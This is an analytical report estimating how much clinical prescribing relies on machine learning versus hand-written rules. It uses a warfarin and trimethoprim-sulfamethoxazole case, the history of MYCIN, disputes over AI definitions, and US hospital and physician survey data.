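# How much clinical prescribing depends on machine learning and how much on rule-based decision support

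## How software takes part in a prescription

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient while they are making a decision. In prescribing, its best-known form is the pop-up warning that two drugs interact. Other forms include prepared lists of orders, dose calculators, risk scores, and newer programs that draft notes or answer medical questions. Most of these tools work inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' records and through which doctors place most of their orders. *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics* repeats an older definition by Wyatt and Spiegelhalter that requires only two or more items of patient data and advice specific to the case, so a warning based on the names of two drugs qualifies.

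Some of this software follows rules that people wrote, and some uses machine learning, in which an algorithm works out a model's internal logic from data. People sometimes call both artificial intelligence, and the two can look the same on screen. Finding out how much prescribing depends on machine learning therefore requires checking how the software works at each step of a prescription.

### One prescription from start to finish

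Suppose a 74-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. She takes warfarin, which slows clotting by blocking the activation of vitamin K. She may have a stroke if she takes too little and bleed if she takes too much. The margin is narrow, so her clinic regularly measures her international normalised ratio (INR), a standard measure of how slowly her blood clots, and tries to keep it between 2 and 3. She comes to hospital with a fever and pain on passing urine. The doctor diagnoses a urinary infection and orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination.

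The two drugs interact badly. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes two likely ways the antibiotic raises the INR: it inhibits CYP2C9, an enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and it disrupts the gut bacteria that make vitamin K. In one study the paper reviews, long-term warfarin users aged 65 or older who had taken this antibiotic had 2.7 times the odds of a hospital admission for bleeding. Another found that the odds of gastrointestinal bleeding were highest six to ten days after the prescription, by which time this patient may well be at home.

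Software can take part before the doctor considers any drug. One program may have flagged the patient on arrival as a possible case of sepsis, and another may have drafted the note of her interview with the doctor. The hospital may also have a guideline tool to help choose the drug, or a model that estimates which antibiotics her bacteria will resist. If the doctor opens the hospital's order set (a prepared group of orders for one condition) for urinary infections, an antibiotic may already be ticked because a committee chose it months earlier. The dose may be filled in too, perhaps after a formula has adjusted it for her kidney function.

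The interaction check usually runs when the doctor places the order. Order entry, the part of the EHR in which clinicians write prescriptions, compares the new drug with the woman's medication list and displays a warning. The doctor can override the warning and continue with the order. The pharmacy then reviews the order again. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, has described an arrangement at two of its hospitals in which an order for both warfarin and this antibiotic triggered a call from a pharmacist, who discussed whether to change the prescription. When the woman's warfarin runs out some months later, software may attach her latest INR to the renewal request or hold the request back because her last test is too old.

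### Four kinds of logic

Four kinds of logic can do this work, and they treat the same patient's data quite differently.

A hand-written rule is an explicit condition. Here, it would make the software show a severe-interaction warning if the medication list contains warfarin and the new order is trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule engine as a set of such rules together with a program that applies them to patient data. The woman gets the same warning whether her INR yesterday was 2.1 or 4.8, unless somebody has added a condition about the INR.

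Hand-written rules draw on data, but somebody also had to interpret the literature to decide which pairs of drugs to list, and the evidence does not always settle that choice. Ciprofloxacin, another antibiotic for urinary infections, inhibits warfarin's breakdown, so a committee that reasoned from mechanism would list the pair. Yet in a hospital chart review that Vega and colleagues report, warfarin patients on ciprofloxacin reached a peak INR of only 2.3, compared with 3.56 for those on ceftriaxone, which does not interfere with the enzymes that break down warfarin. A committee that relied on this review alone would warn about ceftriaxone first.

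A statistical risk score is a formula with few inputs, which researchers fit to patient data by conventional regression and then leave fixed. Janse, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts*, set out the arithmetic. The formula multiplies each input *x* by a coefficient *β* and adds the products to a constant, which gives a linear predictor, *LP*. Logistic regression, the usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome, then turns this sum into a probability:

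LP = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−LP))

Suppose that a score for serious bleeding within a month starts from −4 and adds 0.5 for age over 70, 0.4 for an earlier bleed and 1 for an interacting antibiotic. (These numbers are invented.) The woman has never had a bleed, so her sum is −2.5 and her risk 7.6%. Without the antibiotic, the sum is −3.5 and the risk 2.9%. Janse and colleagues warn against reading the difference as the harm she would avoid by taking another drug. The coefficients describe how patients in the original data differed from one another, and most such models do not estimate what would happen if a doctor changed one of the inputs.

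With a machine-learning model, people specify much less in advance, and a flexible algorithm finds the structure in the data. A simple example is *k*-nearest neighbours. To estimate whether the woman's bacteria will resist the antibiotic, the program searches the hospital's records for, say, the 50 earlier patients most like her in age, past cultures and recent antibiotic use. If 15 of them had resistant bacteria, it estimates a 30% chance of resistance. The method has no hand-written rule or coefficient for recent antibiotic use. Neural networks and boosted trees (large collections of small decision trees) capture more complex patterns but are harder to understand.

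Such an estimate could help her doctor because laboratory cultures take several days, as Bosetti, Grant and Catho (2025) point out in *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*. They also describe machine-learning algorithms as continuously learning from new data. That seems too general, since a hospital can train a model once and then use it unchanged, as it would a risk score.

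A language model is a machine-learning model trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the notes of the woman's visit and a question about treatment, it produces an answer one token at a time. It might answer that this antibiotic can raise the INR and that the doctor should choose another drug or repeat the blood test within days. This may match the rule's warning, but it is less predictable because it depends on what the notes contain and how the doctor phrases the question, and a second run may give a different answer. However, a language model can pick up the words "blood thinner" in a scanned letter, which a rule that checks only the medication list would miss.

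Working systems can combine rules and statistics. Chazard, Boudry and colleagues (2021), in *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, used past records of patients on vitamin K antagonists, the drug class that includes warfarin, to work towards data-based filtering of alerts. In such a system, people still write the rules, and statistics determine when a doctor sees the result. For antibiotics, Bosetti and colleagues write that most systems follow expert rules and that machine-learning systems remain mostly experimental. They add that the tools in use at the US Veterans Health Administration, in the British National Health Service and in the modules of Epic, the leading American EHR supplier, are still rule-based. They give one reference for the statement about those three and no count, so it is best read as expert judgement.

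### MYCIN and what came after it

*Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, developed in Leeds, to 1971. Around the same time, the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen was working at Stanford on MEDIPHOR, which warned of drug interactions. MYCIN, the best-known medical program of the period, grew out of that work. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter that MYCIN's makers published in 1984, Cohen, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and a medical student, Edward Shortliffe, first wanted a monitor that would check antibiotic prescriptions as MEDIPHOR checked pairs of drugs. The monitor would have had to draw on three separate Stanford computers and would have needed far more medical knowledge than an interaction checker. They instead built a program that asked the doctor questions and then recommended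 treatment, and they named it after the ending of many antibiotic names.

MYCIN's knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules. A short summary titled *MYCIN* gives an example: if the infection is a primary bacteraemia, the culture comes from a normally sterile site and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The program started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and worked backwards through chains of rules to the facts it needed, whereas an interaction alert typically involves a single step. The team planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. According to the chapter *Major Lessons from This Work*, they retired its infection rules in 1978, even though studies had found its decisions excellent.

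The software that hospitals did adopt was more like MEDIPHOR. They introduced computerised order entry, and companies such as First Databank sold them ready-made tables of interacting drugs to check orders against. *Harnessing the power of clinical decision support systems* dates the integration of decision support with electronic health records to the 1990s and 2000s. Developers could train machine-learning models once those records held enough data.

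MYCIN's makers called their rules artificial intelligence. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* defines AI as the part of computer science that deals with "symbolic, nonalgorithmic methods of problem solving", and contrasts it with numerical work. That definition includes if-then rules but excludes regression formulas. One of the project's medical aims was to show that symbolic rules could handle problems for which researchers had mostly used statistics. In 2025, Alnattah and colleagues still called rule engines an important part of AI.

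### The disputed border between regression and machine learning

The current argument over what counts as machine learning is mostly about regression. A regression program also derives its coefficients from data, so many people count it as machine learning, as Janse and colleagues note. Much of the apparent difference between statistics and machine learning is vocabulary. Statisticians say "predictor" and "estimation" where machine learning researchers say "feature" and "learning". Logistic regression is mathematically the same as a neural network with a single neuron and the usual S-shaped output, so there is no obvious point between one neuron and a million at which statistics ends and machine learning begins.

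Even a single paper can use "machine learning" in two senses. *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making* compared several models in adults with HIV, and logistic regression was slightly better than the others at separating patients with the syndrome from those without it. In the title, "machine learning" covers all the models, but a heading inside the paper contrasts logistic regression with machine learning.

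Risk scores and machine learning do differ in degree. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* lists conditions that favour machine learning, including very large datasets, images, free text and many interacting inputs. Typical clinical data have few predictors, a lot of noise and a yes-or-no outcome, and with such data the extra flexibility of machine learning often gains little. A fixed formula that a doctor could work out by hand is also easier to inspect than a boosted-tree model. It is therefore reasonable to separate risk scores from machine learning, although the line between them is a convention.

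Regulators have not settled which software counts as AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act and are not binding, count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because they draw inferences from encoded knowledge. The guidelines exclude software that only executes fixed rules written by people, which probably includes a simple drug-interaction alert. They also exclude systems based on linear or logistic regression, on the ground that these do not go beyond "basic data processing". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) replied that logistic regression does fall within the Act's definition. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* similarly objects that the Act treats the capacity to infer as the key characteristic of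 AI, yet the guidelines exclude methods that, by their own account, can infer. This objection seems strong, because the guidelines treat a method's long use as a sign that it is basic, and how long a method has been used has little bearing on whether it learns from data.

American surveys instead use the term "predictive AI", which covers both machine learning and traditional statistical models. A hospital that ran only MYCIN would therefore be using AI according to the Commission, but probably not according to the surveys. A hospital that ran only a logistic bleeding score would not be using AI according to the Commission, but probably would be according to the surveys.

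Estimates of how many hospitals use AI depend on what counts as AI. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, sorted hospitals by the most advanced kind of predictive model they reported in 2024. Machine-learning models were part of the EHR at 52.3% of hospitals. Another 16.2% had only other predictive models in the EHR, such as regressions, and 7.8% used predictive models of either sort but reported none in the EHR. The share of hospitals with "AI" is therefore 52%, 69% or 76%, depending on which of these groups are included. None of these figures includes hand-written rules. Counting those too, as the older usage of "AI" did, would presumably include nearly every hospital with electronic order entry.

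### Four levels of dependence

We cannot tell how far a prescription depends on a tool just from the kind of logic the tool contains. At the lowest level, the tool is installed but not used. The woman's hospital may have a resistance model switched on in its EHR, but if her doctor never opens it, the prescription does not depend on it.

At the next level, the software shows its output to the clinician. For example, a doctor may glance at a drug interaction warning and override it, as clinicians often do, and the order goes through unchanged.

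At the next level up, the software's output changes the order. The doctor sees the warning and picks another antibiotic, or keeps the antibiotic and reduces the warfarin. It is hard to establish that the alert caused the change, because some doctors would have remembered the interaction unaided and in some hospitals a pharmacist would have called anyway. Establishing it requires knowing what similar doctors do without the alert.

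At the highest level, the software decides the order without a clinician's approval. For example, a program might renew the woman's warfarin whenever her last INR is recent and within range, and send the prescription to the pharmacy before any clinician has seen it. The European Commission similarly says that a recommendation becomes a decision once a system applies it automatically.

The levels don't depend on how sophisticated the logic is. That renewal program needs only a hand-written rule with two conditions, whereas a large neural network can stay at the "installed" level for years. Rules can also come close to deciding a prescription by blocking it. In a trial that Penn Medicine reported, researchers gave some clinicians an alert on the same pair of drugs, warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, that was almost impossible to override. The alert was highly effective at changing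 prescribing, but the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had received a drug they needed too late. Order sets are harder to classify, because a doctor who signs a list with the antibiotic already ticked has formally approved it but may not have really chosen it.

### Direct and indirect dependence

In all of these examples, the prescription depends directly on the tool, because the tool's output is about the drug. A prescription can also depend on software indirectly, when a tool shapes the diagnosis and the diagnosis leads to the drug. Suppose the woman also has a cough, and a machine-learning program marks a shadow on her chest X-ray. The doctor diagnoses pneumonia, opens the pneumonia order set and signs for the antibiotic on it. The only software used to choose the drug was hand-written logic, but without the image model she might have received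 a different drug.

More hospitals seem to use software that influences prescribing indirectly than software that recommends treatments. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey in which 41% of hospitals reported using AI to recommend treatments, 55% to help interpret medical images, and 70% to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illness. The survey counted regression as AI and did not follow any image or risk estimate through to a prescription. Many of the diagnoses would surely have been the same without the software. An estimate of machine learning's role in prescribing should therefore include more than the tools that name a drug, without crediting machine learning with every drug that a patient receives after a scan.

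Prescribing can also depend on machine learning indirectly, through the patient's record. In the same survey, 73% of hospitals used AI to draft notes from recordings of clinical encounters, which is a task for language models. If such a draft leaves out the woman's warfarin and a hurried doctor updates her medication list from it, the hand-written interaction rule matches only one of its two drugs and no warning appears.

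## What hospitals and clinicians report using

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals reported using predictive AI in their electronic health records, up from 66% in 2023. Both figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a data brief for the federal office in charge of health information technology. The 71% is a share of hospitals, not of patients or prescriptions, and "predictive AI" includes ordinary regression, so the figure doesn't show how much hospital care depends on machine learning.

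### How the hospital survey works

The American Hospital Association, a trade body, runs the survey each year with federal money. It asks every hospital's chief executive to have the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer, fill in the form. That person should know which software the hospital has bought and switched on, but may know much less about how doctors use it.

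The 2024 survey got answers from 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals, a response rate of 51%, down from 58% the year before. To make the answers represent all such hospitals, the researchers estimated each hospital's chance of responding from its size, ownership, region and a few other characteristics, and gave more weight to hospitals that were less likely to respond. If a hospital had a 40% chance of responding and did, it would count as 2.5 hospitals. The weighting corrects for differences in those characteristics, but if a hospital with AI is more willing to answer than a similar hospital without it, the estimate of AI use will still be too high.

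The association asked hospitals whether they used any machine-learning or other predictive models that displayed output, such as risk scores or decision support, in the EHR or in an app opened from it. Respondents answered separately for machine learning and for other predictive models. The form's example of a non-machine-learning model was APACHE IV, a regression-based score that estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of dying. A hospital that answered yes to either question counted as a user of predictive AI, whether it used one score on one ward or fifty models every day.

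The calculation seems sound. MedTech Dive reported that another analysis of the 2023 answers, published in *Health Affairs*, produced a figure of about 65%.

In 2024, 96% of hospitals with more than 400 beds used predictive AI, compared with 59% of those with fewer than 100. The figure was 86% for members of multi-hospital systems and 37% for independent hospitals. Because large hospitals treat more patients, the share of inpatients in a hospital with predictive AI is probably above 71%.

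The EHR supplier matters about as much. Among hospitals with Epic, the market leader, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals with any other supplier. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 80% got at least some of their models from their EHR supplier. Many hospitals may therefore have predictive AI mainly because it came with their records system.

The figures can also change sharply because a hospital system that adopts a tool can change the answers of all its hospitals at once. Among hospitals that got their models only from sources other than the EHR developer, the share using predictive AI for billing rose by 60 percentage points in one year. Chang and colleagues attribute such jumps partly to decisions by whole systems.

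### From 71% of hospitals to treatment recommendations

Most of the reported uses do not directly involve prescribing. Among hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, 92% used it to predict inpatients' risks, such as sepsis or a fall, and 87% to identify high-risk outpatients. Administrative uses grew fastest, with billing rising from 36% to 61% of hospitals with predictive AI and scheduling from 51% to 67%. Treatment recommendation rose from 43% to about 45%, a change that was not statistically significant.

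These percentages refer to hospitals that already used predictive AI. To get a share of all hospitals, we have to multiply:

0.71 × 0.45 ≈ 0.32

So about 32% of hospitals reported having any predictive model that recommended treatments. The same calculation for 2023 gives 28%.

The 45% is consistent with the brief's more detailed figures. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 80% had models from their EHR developer, and 53% of those reported treatment recommendation as a use. Of the other 20%, 16% did. The combined share is 0.80 × 0.53 + 0.20 × 0.16, or about 46%, which matches apart from rounding. More than nine in ten of the hospitals reporting treatment recommendation were therefore using their EHR developer's models, though not necessarily for that purpose.

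Chang and colleagues suggest that few hospitals use AI to recommend treatments because errors there are risky. This is plausible, but the source they cite is a university web page about medical billing. The gap between 53% and 16% suggests instead that hospitals tend to have this function when their EHR supplier offers it.

Missing answers affect the result in two opposite ways. For the 71%, the researchers left out hospitals that skipped the question or answered "don't know", which reduced the sample to 2,080 and raised the percentage. For the list of uses, they counted missing answers as "no", which lowers the 45% if some of those hospitals did have such a tool. The first choice makes little difference. Everson and colleagues kept the "don't knows" when they analysed the same 2024 survey with 2,174 hospitals, and by their categories 68.5% of hospitals had predictive models in the EHR. With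 that figure, the 32% becomes 31%. The brief does not give enough information to work out the effect of the second choice.

A more serious problem is that the 32% figure counts hospitals, not prescriptions. A hospital would have given the association the same answer whether its model advised on a few orders or all of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of these hospitals writes 500,000 medication orders a year and has one model, which advises on antibiotics for 5,000 of them. The model would take part in 1% of orders at those hospitals and, if all hospitals were the same size, in about 0.3% of orders overall. It would change even fewer, because doctors would ignore some of the advice and some of the rest would match what they were going to order anyway.

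The survey item also covers treatments other than drugs. Its wording is "recommend treatments", with the example of finding similar patients and their outcomes, so a tool that shows a surgeon how earlier patients fared after two kinds of operation would qualify. The association asked only whether the hospital had "applied" models to this use. A yes therefore means that the tool is installed and presumably that somebody sees its output, but the output may not change orders.

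It is unclear how much of the 32% is machine learning. Chang and colleagues open their brief by describing predictive AI as something that "leverages machine learning" and give the wider definition only later, so a hurried reader could easily take the whole 71% for machine learning. In Everson and colleagues' analysis, 54.8% of hospitals had non-machine-learning models in the EHR, roughly 52% had machine-learning models, and many had both.

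The association did not ask which kind of model recommended the treatments. If hospitals with and without machine learning were equally likely to report this use, about three-quarters of the 32%, or 24% of all hospitals, would have both machine learning and a model that recommends treatments. In some of those, that model would be a regression, so the true share of hospitals where machine learning recommends treatments could be well below 24%. It could also be somewhat higher if hospitals with machine learning are more likely to use models this way. A chief information officer who bought a score from a supplier may not know how it was built, which adds errors in both directions.

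### The 2025 survey

The next survey ran from April to October 2025, and Richwine and colleagues published their analysis of it in October 2026. The response rate was 55%, and the analysis covers 2,203 hospitals. Predictive AI of any kind was in use at 69% of them. (One sentence in the paper gives 66%, but the table and the conclusion give 69%. The 66% seems to be the share of hospitals that used both predictive and generative AI.)

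Only 57% reported predictive AI integrated with the EHR, down from 71% in 2024, but it is unlikely that so many hospitals switched their models off. Richwine and colleagues counted "don't know" as non-use, which explains only a few points of the drop, since the 2024 figure on a similar basis was 68.5%. The new form probably explains more. The 2024 form counted an app opened from the EHR as part of the EHR. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) has separate questions about AI that is integrated into the EHR and AI that is not, and no longer mentions such apps. Some hospitals may therefore have reported the same software as integrated in 2024 and as not integrated in 2025.

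Treatment recommendation moved in the opposite direction, to 41% of all hospitals. The table compares the two surveys, using figures from Chang and colleagues for 2023 and 2024 and from Richwine and colleagues for 2025. The "calculated" column shows the 2024 figures for users multiplied by 71%.

| Use | Users of predictive AI, 2023 | Users of predictive AI, 2024 | All hospitals, 2024 (calculated) | All hospitals, 2025 |
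|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict inpatients' risks | 92% | 92% | 65% | 70% |
| Identify high-risk outpatients | 78% | 87% | 62% | 59% |
| Facilitate scheduling | 51% | 67% | 48% | 53% |
| Simplify billing | 36% | 61% | 43% | 53% |
| Recommend treatments | 43% | 45% | 32% | 41% |
| Monitor health | 34% | 33% | 23% | 39% |

Some of the rise from 32% to 41% in a year may be real, but the survey question also changed. In 2024 the association asked about uses of "machine learning or other predictive models", and in 2025 it asked about uses of any type of AI, including language models. A hospital that gave its doctors a medical chatbot in 2025 could reasonably have ticked "recommend treatments", even though the form lists this among the predictive uses. Some respondents do seem to have mixed up the types. For example, 1,622 hospitals reported using AI to predict inpatients' risks, but only 1,605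 reported using any predictive AI.

The form for the following year should remove some of this uncertainty, though not for prescribing. The American Hospital Association (2026) added follow-up questions to it about whether certain tools are in routine use or only in a pilot. The questions cover tools for sepsis, falls, bleeding on head scans and collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, among others, but not tools for treatment recommendation.

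### Generative AI in hospital records

Generative AI produces new text, images or sound, and in hospitals it mostly means language models. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI integrated with their EHR in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to integrate it within a year. Adoption again varied widely by EHR supplier: 48.8% of hospitals using Epic had it, compared with 15.6% of those using Oracle and 14.3% of those using Meditech.

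In 2025, 61% of hospitals used generative AI in their EHR, almost twice the 31.5% that did in 2024 and about five points above the 56% implied by hospitals' plans. Richwine and colleagues report a 2025 figure of 77%, which they describe as more than double the 2024 rate and far above what hospitals had planned, but their 2025 figure includes tools outside the EHR and the 2024 figure does not.

The 2025 form lists eight uses of generative AI, and none of them is choosing a drug. The most common by far is writing notes from recorded visits, followed by suggesting billing codes (45% of hospitals) and drafting messages to patients (42%). Several less common uses involve medicines more closely. AI drafted discharge summaries (34%), which usually list the drugs a patient should take at home. It also summarised the charts of patients arriving from another setting (26%) and wrote requests for prior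 authorisation, an insurer's advance approval (30%). The doctor has already picked the drug when such a request is written, though a refusal may force a change.

Besides these, 54% of hospitals reported using AI for "clinical decision support". The form does not define this term and lists it as a general use that could involve predictive or generative AI. One hospital might have ticked it for a sepsis alert and another for a chatbot that answers dosing questions. Some may even have counted ordinary interaction alerts, although the form's definition of AI does not include hand-written rules.

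### What doctors say they use

Surveys of doctors give more direct evidence about prescribers than surveys of hospitals do. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which uses the association's preferred term for AI, collected responses from 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), from the association's news service, reports an "81% use rate" from the survey.

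Of the 1,342 doctors who answered the question, 72% picked at least one of 17 listed AI uses as part of their practice. The association reached 81% by adding the 9% who were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered. The 72% figure is better because those uncertain doctors are not confirmed users. Reported use was 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024, so even by the stricter count it has nearly doubled in three years.

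The reported uses include both writing and looking up information. For writing, 30% of doctors used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, 28% to summarise charts, and 19% to draft replies to patients. These tools can affect a prescription through the patient's record, but doctors don't use them to look up what to prescribe.

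The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Most questions about drugs and doses probably belong in this category. For example, a doctor might ask a language model which antibiotic to give a patient on warfarin, then write the prescription. But the category also includes uses that don't lead to a prescription, such as preparing a lecture. Assistive diagnosis, which could influence prescribing indirectly, was at 17%.

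Doctors can report fairly well on tools they open themselves, such as chatbots, and the rise from 13% to 39% is too large to dismiss as a sampling artefact. They report less reliably on software that runs in the background. A doctor who gets a sepsis warning usually can't tell whether a hand-written rule, a regression or a neural network produced it, and so might overreport or underreport AI. The American Medical Association did not check the answers against what practices had installed, and it acknowledges that some of the growth may come from doctors getting better at recognising AI. Participation was voluntary, so doctors interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part.

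Surveys are also limited because doctors often don't know what they would have prescribed without the tool, and a better questionnaire would not fix this. A doctor who checks a dose and finds the expected answer may remember the tool as useful, although it changed nothing. Another may have adopted a suggestion without noticing.

### Questions about drugs and doses

A few surveys have asked about drugs directly, all of them from companies with a commercial interest. eMarketer's *Doctors use search more than AI for drug information* reports one by the consultancy Bain & Company. For questions about medications, treatments and drug interactions, 30% of doctors used ChatGPT or another AI tool frequently and 27% occasionally, while 72% used search engines frequently and 22% occasionally. Only 3% of doctors called AI very impactful in their treatment decisions, compared with 18% for search engines.

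The gap between 57% and 3% in the Bain survey suggests that doctors consult AI about drugs much more often than they rely on it for the final decision, or at least more often than they think they do. But AI is hard to separate from search, because search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the links, and a doctor who reads only the summary may still call it a search. The American Medical Association counted "AI-assisted internet search" as AI when it asked doctors about their personal use.

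*Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, from the drug-reference software publisher Wolters Kluwer, puts doctors' use of AI for "diagnosis support or checking drug interactions" at 41%, a category that unhelpfully combines two quite different tasks. For nurses, the figure for checking drug interactions alone is 37%. Hand-written rules already check for interactions at order entry, so some clinicians evidently use language models alongside the rules or before them. If the doctor treating the woman on warfarin asks a chatbot first and picks another antibiotic as a result, the interaction warning never appears, and the hospital's alert records don't show the exchange.

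The best-documented of these chatbots is OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions with references to the medical literature. The company estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily, according to O'Reilly. A study of the platform's logs, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, gives much more detail. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, which holds the data and helped to analyse them, so these figures are not independent of the company either.

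Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) summarises a study which found that 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly active users grew from 355 to 703,265.

The logs make the estimate of 40% daily use look too high. Physicians were 58% of the clinicians in the study. If they were also 58% of monthly users, about 410,000 physicians used the platform in a month, or roughly 40% of the million or so practising doctors in the United States. For 40% to use it daily, nearly every physician who opened it in a given month would have to open it every day.

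The topics physicians ask about are more relevant to prescribing than the totals. A French-language article for Swiss doctors, *OpenEvidence* (2026), reports that 33.1% of physicians' questions concerned treatment and 13.9% diagnosis. It notes that most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis or exam questions, so the tools' reliability in choosing a treatment or dose remains largely unknown. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions were outside the doctor's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Doctors are presumably least able to spot wrong answers to these questions.

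"Treatment" in these logs also covers general management, so fewer than a third of the questions were about drugs and doses. Still, if treatment also made up a third of the questions from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, the total would be about 90 million treatment questions in two and a half years, most of them presumably towards the end. The logs are far better evidence of direct use of machine learning in treatment decisions than the hospital survey, because they record actual questions and do not rely on anyone's memory. They do not record what the doctor did next, so a question asked before choosing a drug would look the same as one asked to double-check an order already signed.

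So far, doctors have largely been able to use such chatbots outside the EHR. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*, reports that the company has launched a version that works with any EHR, has no licence or integration fees, and offers evidence in the context of the record. If hospitals adopt it, doctors will be able to use the chatbot on the same screens as their orders. It might then also be possible to compare a doctor's question with the prescription that followed.

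### Orders prepared from a recorded visit

In 2025, 73% of hospitals used ambient scribes, which write notes from recorded visits. These tools are mainly for paperwork, but they can also draft a prescription from the same recording.

Suppose the doctor tells the woman on warfarin, "I'd normally give you trimethoprim-sulfa, but with your warfarin we'll use cephalexin for a week." The software turns the recording into text, and a language model drafts the note. To prepare an order, the model also has to identify what the doctor has decided to do. Here it should pick out cephalexin and discard the other antibiotic. The software then matches the name to an entry in the hospital's drug list and fills in the order form. The doctor gave the duration but no dose, so the software might leave the dose blank or use the list's default, which people set in advance. The order stays unsigned until the doctor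 checks it. The same interaction rules apply to it as to an order typed by hand.

When a model correctly drafts an order from what the doctor says, the prescription hardly depends on machine learning, since the doctor chose the drug and the model only entered it. It depends on the model when something goes wrong. The model might draft an order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole because the doctor mentioned it before choosing another drug, in which case the hand-written interaction rule becomes the main safeguard. Or the doctor might sign a default dose without really looking at it, as can happen with a pre-ticked box in an order set. A tool could also recommend care that nobody mentioned, such as an extra INR test in three days, rather than just record what was said.

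The hospital and physician surveys do not measure how often ambient scribes prepare orders. The American Hospital Association's 2025 survey listed writing notes from recordings as a use of AI but did not list preparing orders, and its 2026 form does not list it either. The closest new question in 2026 is about "agentic AI" that completes tasks autonomously, such as a scheduling agent, and it does not clearly cover a draft order that waits for a doctor's signature. Preparing orders is also not among the seven leading uses that the American Medical Association reports. The 73% is therefore a rough ceiling on the share of hospitals where ambient scribes could have prepared orders in 2025. To count the orders that began as drafts from a recording, researchers would need EHR logs that label those drafts and show what the doctor changed before signing.

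## What records of alerts and order sets show

Hospitals keep much better records of rule-based alerts than of orders drafted from recordings. When the EHR shows a doctor a warning, it usually logs the drug, the type of warning and the doctor's response. Researchers have studied these responses since at least 2000. The logs let them see whether a doctor went ahead with an order after a warning, which the surveys of hospitals and doctors could not show.

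### How common rule-based checks are

In 2008, 9% of American hospitals had at least a basic EHR. By 2024, more than 99% had a federally certified one. Both figures are from *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) by ONC, the federal health IT office that also published the 71% estimate for predictive AI. The EHR figures and the AI estimate rely on the same hospital survey, but few chief information officers are likely to misreport whether their hospital has an EHR.

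One of the certification criteria, ONC's *§170.315(a)(4) Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE*, requires the software to warn automatically of conflicts with the patient's listed drugs and allergies before an order is completed in computerised provider order entry (CPOE). ONC has clarified that the checks need to work only during order entry and only on structured data (coded entries, not free text).

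Developers can certify a product for some criteria and not others, so the 99% is not exactly the share of hospitals with interaction checks, though it is probably close. The United States spent more than $30 billion on incentives for EHR adoption, and hospitals had to use decision support to qualify. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that most hospitals installed a commercial drug database for this purpose.

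The criterion on interactions also seems to have remained in place after a recent round of deregulation. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC cut 14 certification criteria and revised seven in October 2026. The earlier proposal, summarised in ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, would have removed a general criterion called "clinical decision support" but left the one on interactions unchanged.

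For hospitals, we can roughly estimate the share of medication orders that rules check. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that large employers founded to rate hospital safety, has a standard for order entry. According to its *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital must put at least 85% of its inpatient medication orders through a computer system with error-prevention software and pass a test of the system's alerts. *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that the share of hospitals meeting the standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025. If all the hospitals Leapfrog assessed were the same size, rules would check at least 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77%, of their inpatient medication orders. Hospitals that Leapfrog does not assess may do worse.

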